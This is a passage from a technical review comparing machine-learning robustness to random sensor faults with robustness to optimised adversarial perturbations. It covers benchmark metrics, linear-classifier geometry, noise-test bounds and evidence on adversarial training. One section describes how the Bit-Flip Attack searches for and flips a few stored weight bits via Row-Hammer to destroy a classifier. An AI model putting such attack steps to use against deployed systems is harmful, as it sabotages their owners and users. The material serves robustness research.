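| Availability | MissingData | Fills a gap of about half the window with the last reading before it |

The numbers are again in standard deviations. "Drift" here is a constant offset, which Brandt and colleagues call a bias. Gradual drift appears only among the faults that Windmann and colleagues reserve for training. Attenuation weakens the signal, while the scaling fault in MuViS-C amplifies it. A reader who compares results by fault name alone could easily pair different faults.

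Windmann and colleagues used published measurements as a guide for some of the maximum severities. For example, Balaban and colleagues had compiled gain factors of 0.3 to 0.7 from aerospace work, and Windmann and colleagues went slightly further, to 0.25. They chose the limits for the timing faults themselves.

Severity also sets how many channels fail. For the scenarios that affect only some channels, the number is

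$$k(s)=1+\big\lfloor s\,(\lceil m/2\rceil-1)\big\rfloor,\qquad s>0,$$

where $m$ is the number of continuous channels, the brackets $\lfloor\,\rfloor$ round down and $\lceil\,\rceil$ round up. The transformer has seven channels, so a severity of 0.2 affects one of them and a severity of 0.7 affects three. A fault at 0.7 is therefore both stronger and more widespread. MissingData affects every channel at any positive severity, since it stands for an outage of the whole system.

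Because the targets stay clean, a model tested on the transformer data must forecast the true oil temperature even if the oil-temperature sensor is stuck. The model's input does not flag the fault. Windmann and colleagues fill gaps with the last valid reading without marking them, so their test does not cover forecasters that rely on a list of missing values.

For each model, the researchers try up to 40 settings and test the version with the lowest error on clean validation data. This matches the position of an operator who has to choose a model before knowing which sensor will fail or how. They then draw 10,000 windows at random from the test data, measure the model's clean error on them, and apply each scenario to the same windows. For each scenario, every window gets a new severity drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

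Let $\mathrm{MSE}_c(f)$ be the mean squared error on the clean windows and $\mathrm{MSE}_p(f)$ the fault-time error, the mean squared error under scenario $p$. The relative degradation under that scenario, and the two worst-scenario scores, are

$$D_p(f)=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_p(f)}{\mathrm{MSE}_c(f)},\qquad D_w(f)=\max_p D_p(f),\qquad \mathrm{MSE}_w(f)=\max_p \mathrm{MSE}_p(f).$$

PatchTST, a transformer network that reads the series in short patches, has a clean error of 0.453 on the road data. Its worst scenario is MissingData, which raises the error to 0.759. This is its worst-scenario fault-time error, and its worst-scenario degradation is 0.759/0.453, or 1.68. For a given model, the same scenario always gives both the highest error and the highest degradation, because each scenario's error is divided by the same clean error.

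The worst-scenario score is the score for the worst kind of fault, and it is still an average over windows, severities and random draws. For example, a model might have an error of 1 on every clean window. A stuck sensor raises the error to 5 on half of the windows, missing data raises it to 5 on the other half, and neither has any effect elsewhere. Each fault has an average error of 3, so the worst-scenario score is 3, even though every window has a fault that raises its error to 5. Windmann and colleagues take the maximum so that averaging with seven mild results doesn't hide a bad one. The maximum achieves this, but it does not find the worst fault for each input.

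The range of severities also affects the score. Suppose a fault's contribution to the squared error grows with the square of its severity, as it does when a linear model passes an offset through to its forecast. The average contribution over uniform severities is then

$$\int_0^1 s^2\,ds=\tfrac13$$

of the contribution at full severity. Windmann and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a distribution that favours mild faults and has a mean severity of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Under that distribution the same calculation gives 1/6, half as much. On the air-quality data, the worst-scenario degradation of the linear model DLinear fell from 1.628 to 1.283, so the excess over 1 did shrink by roughly half. Nothing about the model had changed. Neither distribution estimates how often each severity occurs in use, and Windmann and colleagues suggest that an operator with records of past faults should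 substitute their own.

### MuViS-C

Brandt and colleagues test virtual sensors, models that estimate a quantity nobody measures directly, such as heart rate from a wristband or tyre temperature from a car's motion. Their nine datasets come from six fields. The ten failure modes are bias, noise, constant and growing gain errors, linear and quadratic drift, outliers, hard and soft saturation, and a hard fault that replaces the whole channel with the constant $3s$.

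The fixed-fault test applies each of 10 failure modes to each channel, one channel at a time, at 20 fixed severities from 0.05 to 1. This gives $10\times6\times20=1{,}200$ test conditions for the six-channel wristband data and 6,600 for a simulated chemical plant with 33 channels. Because only one channel fails at a time, an engineer can see which sensor the model depends on most.

The first of their three measures, mean performance under corruption, averages the root-mean-square error (RMSE) over all these conditions:

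$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac1N\sum_{d,c,s}\mathrm{RMSE}_{d,c,s}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of conditions, and $d$, $c$ and $s$ stand for the failure mode, the channel and the severity. The second measure, relative performance under corruption, divides the first by the model's clean error:

$$\mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The wristband models' errors under faults, given earlier, are values of mPC, and their ratios are values of rPC.

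These ratios use root-mean-square errors, while SensorFault-Bench uses mean squared errors. For a single fault at a single severity, a 20% increase in root-mean-square error is a 44% increase in mean squared error. A degradation of 1.44 on SensorFault-Bench can therefore correspond to the same damage as 1.20 on the other benchmark.

Averaging over channels can hide dependence on a single sensor. Suppose faults on one channel double a model's error on average, while faults on the other channels have no effect. The model's rPC is $1+1/6$, or about 1.17, with 6 channels, but only about 1.03 with 33, although faults on the important channel do the same harm in both cases. Per-channel results are more useful than the average for deciding which sensor to duplicate.

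The third measure looks for early collapse. As a reference, Brandt and colleagues use a predictor that ignores the sensors and always returns the average of the training targets. The baseline crossing severity is the lowest severity at which any fault on any channel makes the model no better than this reference:

$$s_{\text{cross}}=\min\{s:\ \mathrm{RMSE}_{d,c,s}\ge\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{naive}}\ \text{for some } d,c\}.$$

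On the heart-rate data, the reference has an error of about 22.8 beats per minute. ModernTCN's error averages 5.27 under faults, but at a severity of 0.45 at least one fault makes it no better than a constant guess. PatchTSMixer has the best ratio on these data, but at least one fault makes it no better than a constant guess at 0.05, the lowest severity tested.

A crossing at severity 0.05 does not necessarily mean that the model is extremely sensitive to tiny disturbances. At that severity, the hard fault replaces the entire channel with the constant 0.15, which removes all the information in the signal. Hard saturation at the same severity clips only readings more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average, and it flattens the whole channel to zero only at severity 1. Almost the same flat line therefore has severity 0.05 as a hard fault and severity 1 as saturation. A low crossing severity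 is a reason to check which fault caused it before calling the model fragile.

The severity scales also help explain why some modes look much harder than others. Averaged across models and datasets, soft saturation raises the error by 7% and hard faults raise it by 92%, partly because saturation leaves most readings unchanged through much of its severity range, while a hard fault never does.

### Failures outside the average

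A large rise in error on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model depends on information that the fault removes or distorts. The result also links the error to a mechanism that an engineer can address. For example, if missing data does the most harm, a second communication link may help more than a better-calibrated sensor.

Windmann and colleagues treat a low degradation as evidence of robustness only in the scenarios they tested, and say that their scores cannot be used to certify safety or set operating limits. An unlisted fault may affect a feature of the signal that none of the listed faults changes, such as the order of events across two channels.

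Combinations of faults are missing too. Ni and colleagues describe a buoy on which a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor at once. In MuViS-C, only one channel ever fails. In SensorFault-Bench, a value fault affects at most about half of the channels, and no window contains both an offset and a gap. Results for single faults do not show how a model performs when several occur together. A model that reads two neighbouring thermometers may still work when either one fails, because the other still measures the temperature, but fail completely when both do.

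Even for a listed fault, the average can conceal a rare disaster. Suppose that one of the 10,000 windows in SensorFault-Bench produces a squared error 100 times the clean average, and the fault leaves the others unchanged. The relative degradation is then

$$\frac{9{,}999\times1+1\times100}{10{,}000}\approx1.01,$$

which looks like almost perfect robustness. And that window is only the worst among the random draws that the tester happened to make, so the same fault could produce a still larger error with a different draw.

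## Why can a model withstand random faults and fail under an optimised perturbation?

A model that combines thousands of numbers can be very sensitive to changes in one direction and barely affected by changes in most others. An optimised perturbation pushes every number the harmful way, so thousands of tiny effects add up. Random noise pushes about half of them the harmful way and half the helpful way, so most of the effects cancel. A linear classifier is simple enough that both cases can be worked out exactly.

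### A linear classifier with 10,000 readings

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 readings by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. For one correctly classified input the score is 0.5, so the answer changes only if the score falls by at least 0.5, a distance called the margin.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers each reading that has a positive weight by 0.005 and raises each reading that has a negative weight by 0.005. Every one of these changes lowers the score by $0.005\times0.01=0.00005$. Together they lower it by

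$$10{,}000\times0.00005=0.5,$$

which takes the input exactly to the boundary.

If a coin toss decides instead whether each reading goes up or down by 0.005, the average effect on the score is zero and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.00005=0.005$, a hundredth of the margin. The attack needed all 10,000 signs to be harmful just to reach the boundary, so random signs reach it with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$. In practice, a test with this noise would never find the error. The two perturbations differ only in their signs, since both move every reading by the same amount and have a Euclidean length of 0.5.

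For weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and a change of size $\varepsilon$ per reading, the two effects are

$$\text{optimised shift}=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|,\qquad \text{standard deviation of random shift}=\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When all weights have the same size, the optimised shift is $\sqrt n$ times the random one, which is 100 times here. If the classifier relies on only one reading, the ratio is 1, and a random sign does as much damage as the optimised one half the time. The gap therefore depends on how many readings influence the score, not on how many the classifier receives.

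*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used the same argument to explain why attacks on images can be so faint. If the average weight has size $m$, the score can move by $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of pixels $n$, while no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The paper also trained a network with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel. This network still misclassified 86.2% of the images from the fast gradient sign method, about three percentage points fewer than without the noise training. The paper argues that zero-mean noise has no effect on average along any fixed direction, so it rarely gives the network a difficult example.

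A large number of readings does not guarantee that a small attack exists. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) objects that some linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples in experiments. This can happen when the margin is large. If the score in the example were 50 instead of 0.5, the attacker would have to change every reading by 0.5. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a small attack exists when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector. In the example, the score is half that length, which is 1, so the boundary is at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. This distance is still small compared with the length of the input, which is about 100 if its readings have a typical size of 1.

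### A constant offset on the same classifier

Now suppose a calibration error lowers all 10,000 readings by 0.005. The fault is the same size as before, but every change has the same sign. It changes the score by the offset times the sum of the weights, so its effect depends on how many weights are positive.

| Positive weights | Negative weights | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
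| 5,050 | 4,950 | 0.005 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the signs of the weights are balanced, the offset has no effect. With a surplus of 100 positive weights, it has as much effect as a typical draw of random noise. If every weight is positive, it has the same effect as the worst-case perturbation of the same size, even though the fault involved no knowledge of the classifier.

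The classifier with balanced signs is not safe from every structured fault. Suppose the readings form a time series, and the classifier has negative weights on the first half and positive weights on the second half, so that it detects a rising trend. A constant offset cancels out. But if the sensor drifts steadily from 0 down to −0.01 over the series, the readings in the second half fall by an average of 0.0075 and those in the first half by 0.0025. The score falls by

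$$5{,}000\times0.01\times(0.0075-0.0025)=0.25,$$

or half the margin. The drift has the same average size as the offset, and it is 50 times as harmful as the standard deviation of the random signs.

A structured fault therefore need not behave like random noise. Its harm depends on how well its pattern matches the weights, which a noise test does not measure. If the weights had random signs, most fixed patterns would act much like noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) gives a result for linear classifiers that holds provided the weight vector is randomly chosen. But training fits the weights to patterns in the data, so a slow drift may match them well because it can look very much like a real trend.

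Real faults are also often much larger than 0.005. The maximum offset in MuViS-C is 3. If the classifier in the example had 5,009 positive weights and 4,991 negative ones, an offset of 3 on all 10,000 readings would move the score by $3\times0.01\times18=0.54$, enough to cross the boundary. The classifier withstands random noise the size of the attack, but much larger noise would be harmful too. With a standard deviation of 3 on each reading, the score would also have a standard deviation of 3, and the classifier would be wrong about 43% of the time.

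### Random directions and random subspaces

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, generalise the comparison by asking how far an input must move before the classifier's answer changes. Let $r$ be the distance from the input to the nearest point on the decision boundary, and $d$ the number of readings in the input. The boundary is typically about $\sqrt d\,r$ away in a random direction.

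They also study an intermediate case, which they call semi-random noise. Chance picks a subspace of $m$ dimensions, meaning all the combinations of $m$ random directions, and an attacker then finds the most harmful perturbation inside it. The required length is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r.$$

The formula follows from how much of the weight vector lies in the subspace. Projecting the vector onto a random subspace keeps about $m/d$ of its squared length, and so about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length. Each unit of movement therefore lowers the score less, and the attacker has to move about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far. The numbers below are for the classifier with 10,000 readings, where $r=0.5$.

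| Directions the attacker may combine ($m$) | Approximate length needed | Typical change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times as long as the smallest one, but ten times shorter than a typical random one. In photographs, a perturbation ten times the minimum may still be too faint to see. Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", scattered over an image at different sizes. It had about one dimension for every 228 in the image, so by the formula the perturbation should be about 15 times as long as the minimum. They searched this subspace and found a faint overlay of words that changed the network's answer to "pineapple", although the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

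For a linear classifier, the main assumption is that the subspace is random and independent of the weights. The word example departs from this because its patterns are not random, as Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge. The constant offset above departs from it completely if all the weights are positive. The estimate is also loose for a single direction, because one random direction may point almost along the boundary and another towards it. It is much tighter for a subspace with a few hundred dimensions.

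For a nonlinear classifier, the boundary between each pair of nearby classes must also be smooth and nearly flat. The reason is that a random direction runs a long way sideways before it meets the boundary. If a boundary has curvature $\kappa$, it departs from a flat plane by about $\kappa\ell^2/2$ at a sideways distance $\ell$. Setting $\ell=\sqrt{d/m}\,r$ and requiring the departure to be small compared with $r$ gives

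$$\kappa r\ll\frac{2m}{d}.$$

The theorem's exact condition has the same form with a smaller constant, at most 0.2. At $m=0.01d$, the boundary can therefore bend no more sharply than a sphere with a radius 500 times the distance $r$. For a single random direction in a large photograph, the sphere's radius must be hundreds of thousands of times $r$.

Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature of real networks directly, so they tested the formula's prediction. On 1,000 images per network, they compared the smallest perturbation in a random subspace with the smallest one overall. When the subspace had 1% of the dimensions, the ratio was on average 4% above the prediction for VGG-19, a large image classifier, and 10% above it for LeNet, a small one, on CIFAR-10. The formula is accurate for these networks and subspaces. But the comparison included no subspace with less than 1% of the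 dimensions, so it does not test the much stricter condition for a single random direction.

### From errors in noise to a nearby error

A model's error rate in random noise can also give an estimate of how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear model, for which all the errors lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Such a region is called a half-space. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in a correctly classified image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is at distance $r$, the error rate $\mu$ and the distance are related by

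$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac r\sigma\right),\qquad r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, and the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The noise itself is much longer than that. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt n$, which does grow with the number of pixels.

| Input | Numbers in the input | Typical length of the noise | Distance to nearest error |
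|---|---|---|---|
| Three readings | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 |

In the large photograph, 99% of random perturbations with a length of about 39 are harmless, but one perturbation with a length of 0.23, about 170 times shorter, causes an error. A model can therefore score 99% in a noise test and still have errors very close to its clean inputs.

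The calculation assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel and an error region shaped like a half-space. Neural networks' decision boundaries are not exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image classifiers. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that gives a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the formula's linear prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

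For one of their photographs, of a panda, the formula gave a good prediction of the distance to the nearest error in one class, but another class had a closer error. With noise of standard deviation 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could end in any class found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

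Another result in the same paper uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution, and holds for an error region of any shape, not only one with a flat boundary. If the model misclassifies a share $\mu<\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With $\sigma=0.1$ and 1% errors, that distance is 0.23. A half-space is the best case for the model, because any other error region of the same probability lies at least as close to the typical noisy copy.

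This theorem concerns the noisy copies rather than the clean image. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.1$, almost every noisy copy lies between 5 and 6 units from the clean image, so almost none lie within 1 unit. A model could therefore be correct everywhere within 1 unit and still misclassify 1% of noisy copies, or have a tiny pocket of errors right next to the clean image and make no measurable errors in noise. Either case would violate the half-space formula without contradicting the theorem. Ford and colleagues found an exception to the formula in an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits, which had become more robust to small perturbations without improving in noise.

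### Where deep networks depart from the linear account

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are made of linear pieces, with the output following a single linear formula within each piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every piece along the straight line from an image to its perturbed version under the fast gradient sign method. If the network were linear near the image, the whole line would lie in one piece, but it crossed many, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction did. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

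Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, which makes them more linear. If excess linearity caused the vulnerability, one would expect more robust networks to be less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether the smoother behaviour causes the robustness or results from it.

These findings are consistent with the good fit of the half-space formula, because a model can have a flat boundary even if its output is nonlinear. For example, a network could compute a weighted sum and then pass it through a steep, uneven curve. The gradient would change size many times on the way to the boundary, but the boundary would still be flat. The distance calculations depend on the shape of the boundary, so they can be accurate even where linear extrapolation of the output fails.

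Researchers have also tried to show that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, discuss one such theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, for images with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. If the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to a class, then the probability that a random image of that class is already misclassified, or becomes so after a mean squared change of at most $\gamma$ per pixel, is at least

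$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

Here $U$ is the class's highest density. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values and each typically changes by 0.01, so $n\gamma=1$. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, $U=1$ and the probability is at least 99.3%. If the class is confined to a thousandth of the possible images, $U$ is at least 1,000, so the bound falls below zero and is uninformative.

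Real photographs resemble the confined case. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, changing the number of pixels but not the content. At higher resolutions, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the possible images, which undermines the theorem's main assumption. Attacks still became easier as the resolution rose, against both ordinary and hardened networks. Dimension clearly matters in these experiments, but they do not settle whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

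Models may fail under optimised perturbations partly because of how they store information. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that represent more features than they have internal dimensions. The features have to share directions, so changing one partly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects. In small linear networks, they calculated the most harmful direction from the weights and compared it with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. For random directions it averaged 0.00. They present this sharing as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, which can also have other causes.

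### Flipped bits in stored weights

Chosen and random changes also differ in their effects when they alter the model's memory instead of its input. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and a memory error can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. An attacker can cause such errors with Row-Hammer, a technique that accesses neighbouring memory cells so often that a bit flips.

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) tested ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, with 8-bit weights totalling 93,516,096 bits.

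| Change to the stored weights | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| 100 random bit flips | Less than 1 percentage point lower |
| 13 chosen bit flips | About 0.1%, the level of random guessing |

There are roughly $10^{94}$ ways to choose 13 of these bits, so the attack cannot try them all. It computes how strongly each bit affects the loss on a small sample of images. In each layer in turn, it flips the most promising bit, records the loss and restores the bit. It then makes the most harmful of these flips permanent and repeats the search. Thirteen is the median number of flips over five runs.

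The size of each change does not explain the difference. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit counts for 128 steps and the lowest for only one. But one bit in eight is a top bit, so 100 random flips hit 12 or 13 of them on average, about as many as the attack flips in total. Where the flips fall in the network also matters. On CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues restricted the attack to one layer of VGG16, another image classifier. Twenty chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.61%. They attribute this difference to errors that grow as they pass through later layers.

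The same damaged weights process every image, so an attacker cannot tailor the bit flips to each one. Rakin and colleagues say this is why accuracy falls only to the level of guessing, whereas it can fall to zero when an attacker perturbs each image separately.

The resistance to random flips depends on the 8-bit format, which limits how much a flip can change a weight. Many models store weights as floating-point numbers, in which some bits set an exponent. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by $2^{128}$, to about $3\times10^{36}$. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight made ResNet-18 useless. One bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so 100 random flips have about a 96% chance of hitting at least one. Ordinary memory errors can therefore destroy a model stored in this format without any search for damaging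 bits.

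## Does robustness to one kind carry over to the other?

Robustness to adversarial perturbations carries over to some fixed faults and not to others. Training a model on small optimised perturbations tends to help when a fault scatters small changes over many readings, as random noise does. It helps much less, and can do harm, when a fault removes information or changes the whole input smoothly. There is less evidence on whether robustness to fixed faults carries over to adversarial perturbations, but some models withstand faults better than their counterparts while being no more robust to attacks.

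Researchers test for carry-over either by comparing a model with an adversarially trained version of itself or by scoring many models on both tests and calculating how well the two rankings agree.

### Small training budgets and corrupted photographs

Early results on photographs conflicted. Rusak and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained ImageNet models did no better than ordinary ones on ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10-C, the version of the benchmark with smaller images. In 2021, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, pointed out that earlier studies had used published robust models without adjusting the training budget. The three trained a ResNet-18 at several $\ell_\infty$ budgets and averaged its accuracy over all 15 corruptions and five severities.

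| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 73.8% |

Adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255 does not improve accuracy on corrupted images, while a budget of 1/255 improves it by eight percentage points. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to lost accuracy on clean images. At 1/255 the network still classified 93.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.1% after ordinary training. Larger budgets reduce clean accuracy further, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The network that best resists attacks may therefore be a worse choice for classifying corrupted photographs.

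The gain was much smaller on larger photographs. On 100 of the ImageNet classes, the best $\ell_\infty$ budget raised corrupted accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best $\ell_2$ budget raised it to 48.4%. Finding the best budget also requires a search, and choosing it by accuracy on the test corruptions means tuning the model on the test data.

Averages over 15 corruptions hide losses on some of them. Adversarial training under the $\ell_2$ norm improved CIFAR-10 accuracy in all four groups of corruption: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. But accuracy on fog and on reduced contrast fell under every method that Kireev and colleagues tried, as it had for Ford and colleagues. One possible reason is that low contrast pulls all the pixels towards the same grey, and fog has a similar effect. An edge that used to span 50 brightness levels might then span only 5, and a network that has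 learned to ignore faint differences may ignore the edge. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it.

Adversarial training also did better than training on random noise, with 83.4% accuracy on the corrupted images against 80.5%, even though several of the test corruptions are themselves random noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 almost always has a length close to 2.8 for a CIFAR-10 image, so noise training shows the network examples at one distance from the clean image and hardly any closer in. Adversarial training does better because it penalises the worst point anywhere within the budget.

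Kireev and colleagues confirmed the effect by measuring the loss of a noise-trained network at different noise levels. The loss was lowest near the training level and rose for both weaker and stronger noise. Adding noise to only half of the training images reduced the problem. Robustness to a fault at one severity may therefore not carry over even to a milder version of the same fault.

### Correlations across 326 image classifiers

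The largest comparison of the two kinds of robustness is *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which scored 326 published ImageNet classifiers on nine properties. The corruption score is a model's accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by its clean accuracy. The adversarial score is the geometric mean of the model's accuracies under two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, also divided by clean accuracy. Without this division, the more accurate models would tend to do better on both tests, and the correlation between the two scores would partly reflect accuracy.

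Hesse and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. They found no significant correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness ($p=0.84$). With 326 models, that $p$-value corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.01 or −0.01. A coefficient of 0.11 would have been significant, so there were enough models to detect even a weak association.

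Liu and colleagues (2025) had reported a positive correlation. Hesse and colleagues tested a similar pool of models, with several sizes of well-known convolutional networks and vision transformers, and obtained a coefficient of 0.65. They used the same two tests as before, so the choice of models must explain the change in correlation.

Models in a narrow pool differ mainly in architecture, size and training data, and improving these can raise both scores. A wider pool also includes training methods that raise one score and lower the other. The clearest case is the three training recipes, A1, A2 and A3, that Wightman and colleagues published in 2021. The recipes combine image augmentation with newer optimisers and a different training objective, and differ mainly in training length. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 networks trained by each recipe with ordinarily trained versions.

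| Training | Score under the simple attacks | Score under AutoAttack | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| A1 (600 passes through the data) | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A2 (300 passes) | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A3 (100 passes) | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These 57 networks make up about 17% of the pool, which is enough to hide a strong correlation among the rest. Suppose the other 269 models ranked identically on both tests, and the 57 had the highest adversarial scores and the lowest corruption scores. Even if the 57 also ranked identically among themselves, the correlation over all 326 would be

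$$1-\frac{6\times269\times57}{326^2-1}\approx0.13.$$

Hesse and colleagues found a positive correlation among transformers and a negative one among convolutional networks. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, not in those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. All 57 networks are convolutional and trained on the standard version, so they probably contribute much of the negative correlation.

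Their high adversarial scores are doubtful, however. Gradient masking is a more likely explanation than the one Hesse and colleagues suggest, that the recipes move the decision boundaries further from the data. If the boundaries had moved, the networks should also hold up reasonably well under AutoAttack, but the A1 score drops from 0.47 to 0.05. The drop is especially strong evidence because AutoAttack appears to have had the smaller budget. Adversarially trained models scored 0.68 under it and only 0.52 under the simple attacks, and a stronger attack with the same budget should not leave more images correct.

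An independent check of these networks' corruption scores would also be worthwhile. A score of 0.06 means that a network with 80% clean accuracy classifies about 5% of the corrupted images correctly, although many of those images are only mildly corrupted. Hesse and colleagues attribute such low scores to overfitting to the training distribution, but a mismatch in how the images were resized or normalised could have a similar effect.

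AutoAttack does not easily settle whether the correlation holds. It reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to scores below 0.1, which is why Hesse and colleagues preferred simpler attacks for their main analysis. They report that their statistically significant conclusions stayed the same under AutoAttack, but this correlation was not significant to begin with. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so it ranks 0.05 above 0.03 even though the attack almost always succeeds at both scores.

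The values of 0.65 and near zero each apply to a particular collection of models, so neither is a general fact about robustness. Even a set of 326 published models is not a random sample of the models an engineer might build.

Comparing models in pairs avoids much of this difficulty. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained models and found that adversarial training raised the average adversarial score from 0.12 to 0.52. The corruption score fell from 0.66 to 0.62, but not significantly. Clean accuracy also fell, from 82% to 74%, so accuracy on the corrupted images dropped from roughly 54% to 46%. Kireev and colleagues similarly found that, with large budgets, the loss of clean accuracy outweighed any benefit.

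### Adversarial training under sensor faults

Sensor data allow a more specific comparison because the benchmarks separate faults by their effect on the signal. In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues trained five forecasting architectures with and without PGD perturbations, and repeated the training twice. They measured the change in worst-scenario degradation, which is the error under the most harmful fault divided by the error on clean data.

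| Dataset | Most harmful faults | Mean change in degradation | Change in the two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | Value faults, mainly noise | −0.136 | −0.341, −0.170 |
| Wind turbine | Value faults, mainly noise | −0.059 | −0.033, −0.103 |
| Electricity transformer | Stuck or missing readings | 0.000 | 0.002, −0.001 |
| Road traffic | Stuck or missing readings | +0.023 | 0.023, 0.009 |

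Adversarial training helped where noise was the main problem, but not where readings froze or went missing. On the road data, it slightly raised the ratio of error under the worst fault to clean error. The 95% interval for this increase across architectures includes zero, but the ratio rose in all three runs. In two of them, forecasts improved both on clean data and under the worst fault, and the ratio rose because clean error fell by a larger proportion.

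Most of the benefit went to models whose degradation was high to begin with. On the Beijing data, the degradation of the linear model DLinear fell from 1.628 to 1.293, and its error under the worst fault fell from 0.536 to 0.425. The degradation of the recurrent network GRU started at 1.251 and fell by only 0.018. GRU's error under the worst fault rose by 0.010 because its clean error had gone up.

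Adversarial training may protect against noise mostly because it exposes a model to changes in the values of its readings, rather than because it searches for the worst perturbation. Windmann and colleagues also tested randomized training, which also changes these values but uses random perturbations instead of optimised ones. It reduced degradation by 0.146 on the Beijing data and 0.036 on the turbine data, close to the results of adversarial training. On the Beijing data, however, it raised clean error by 0.026, compared with 0.004 for PGD.

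A small linear example shows why the benefit may not extend to every fault. Two sensors measure the temperature of the same tank, and a model estimates the temperature as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. One model uses the weights 5 and −4, and the other uses 0.5 and 0.5. Both are exact when the sensors agree and work properly. As with the earlier linear classifier, an attacker who can change each reading by up to $\varepsilon$ can cause an error of $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $9\varepsilon$ for the first model and $\varepsilon$ for the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model. The errors below show how much this choice helps under different faults.

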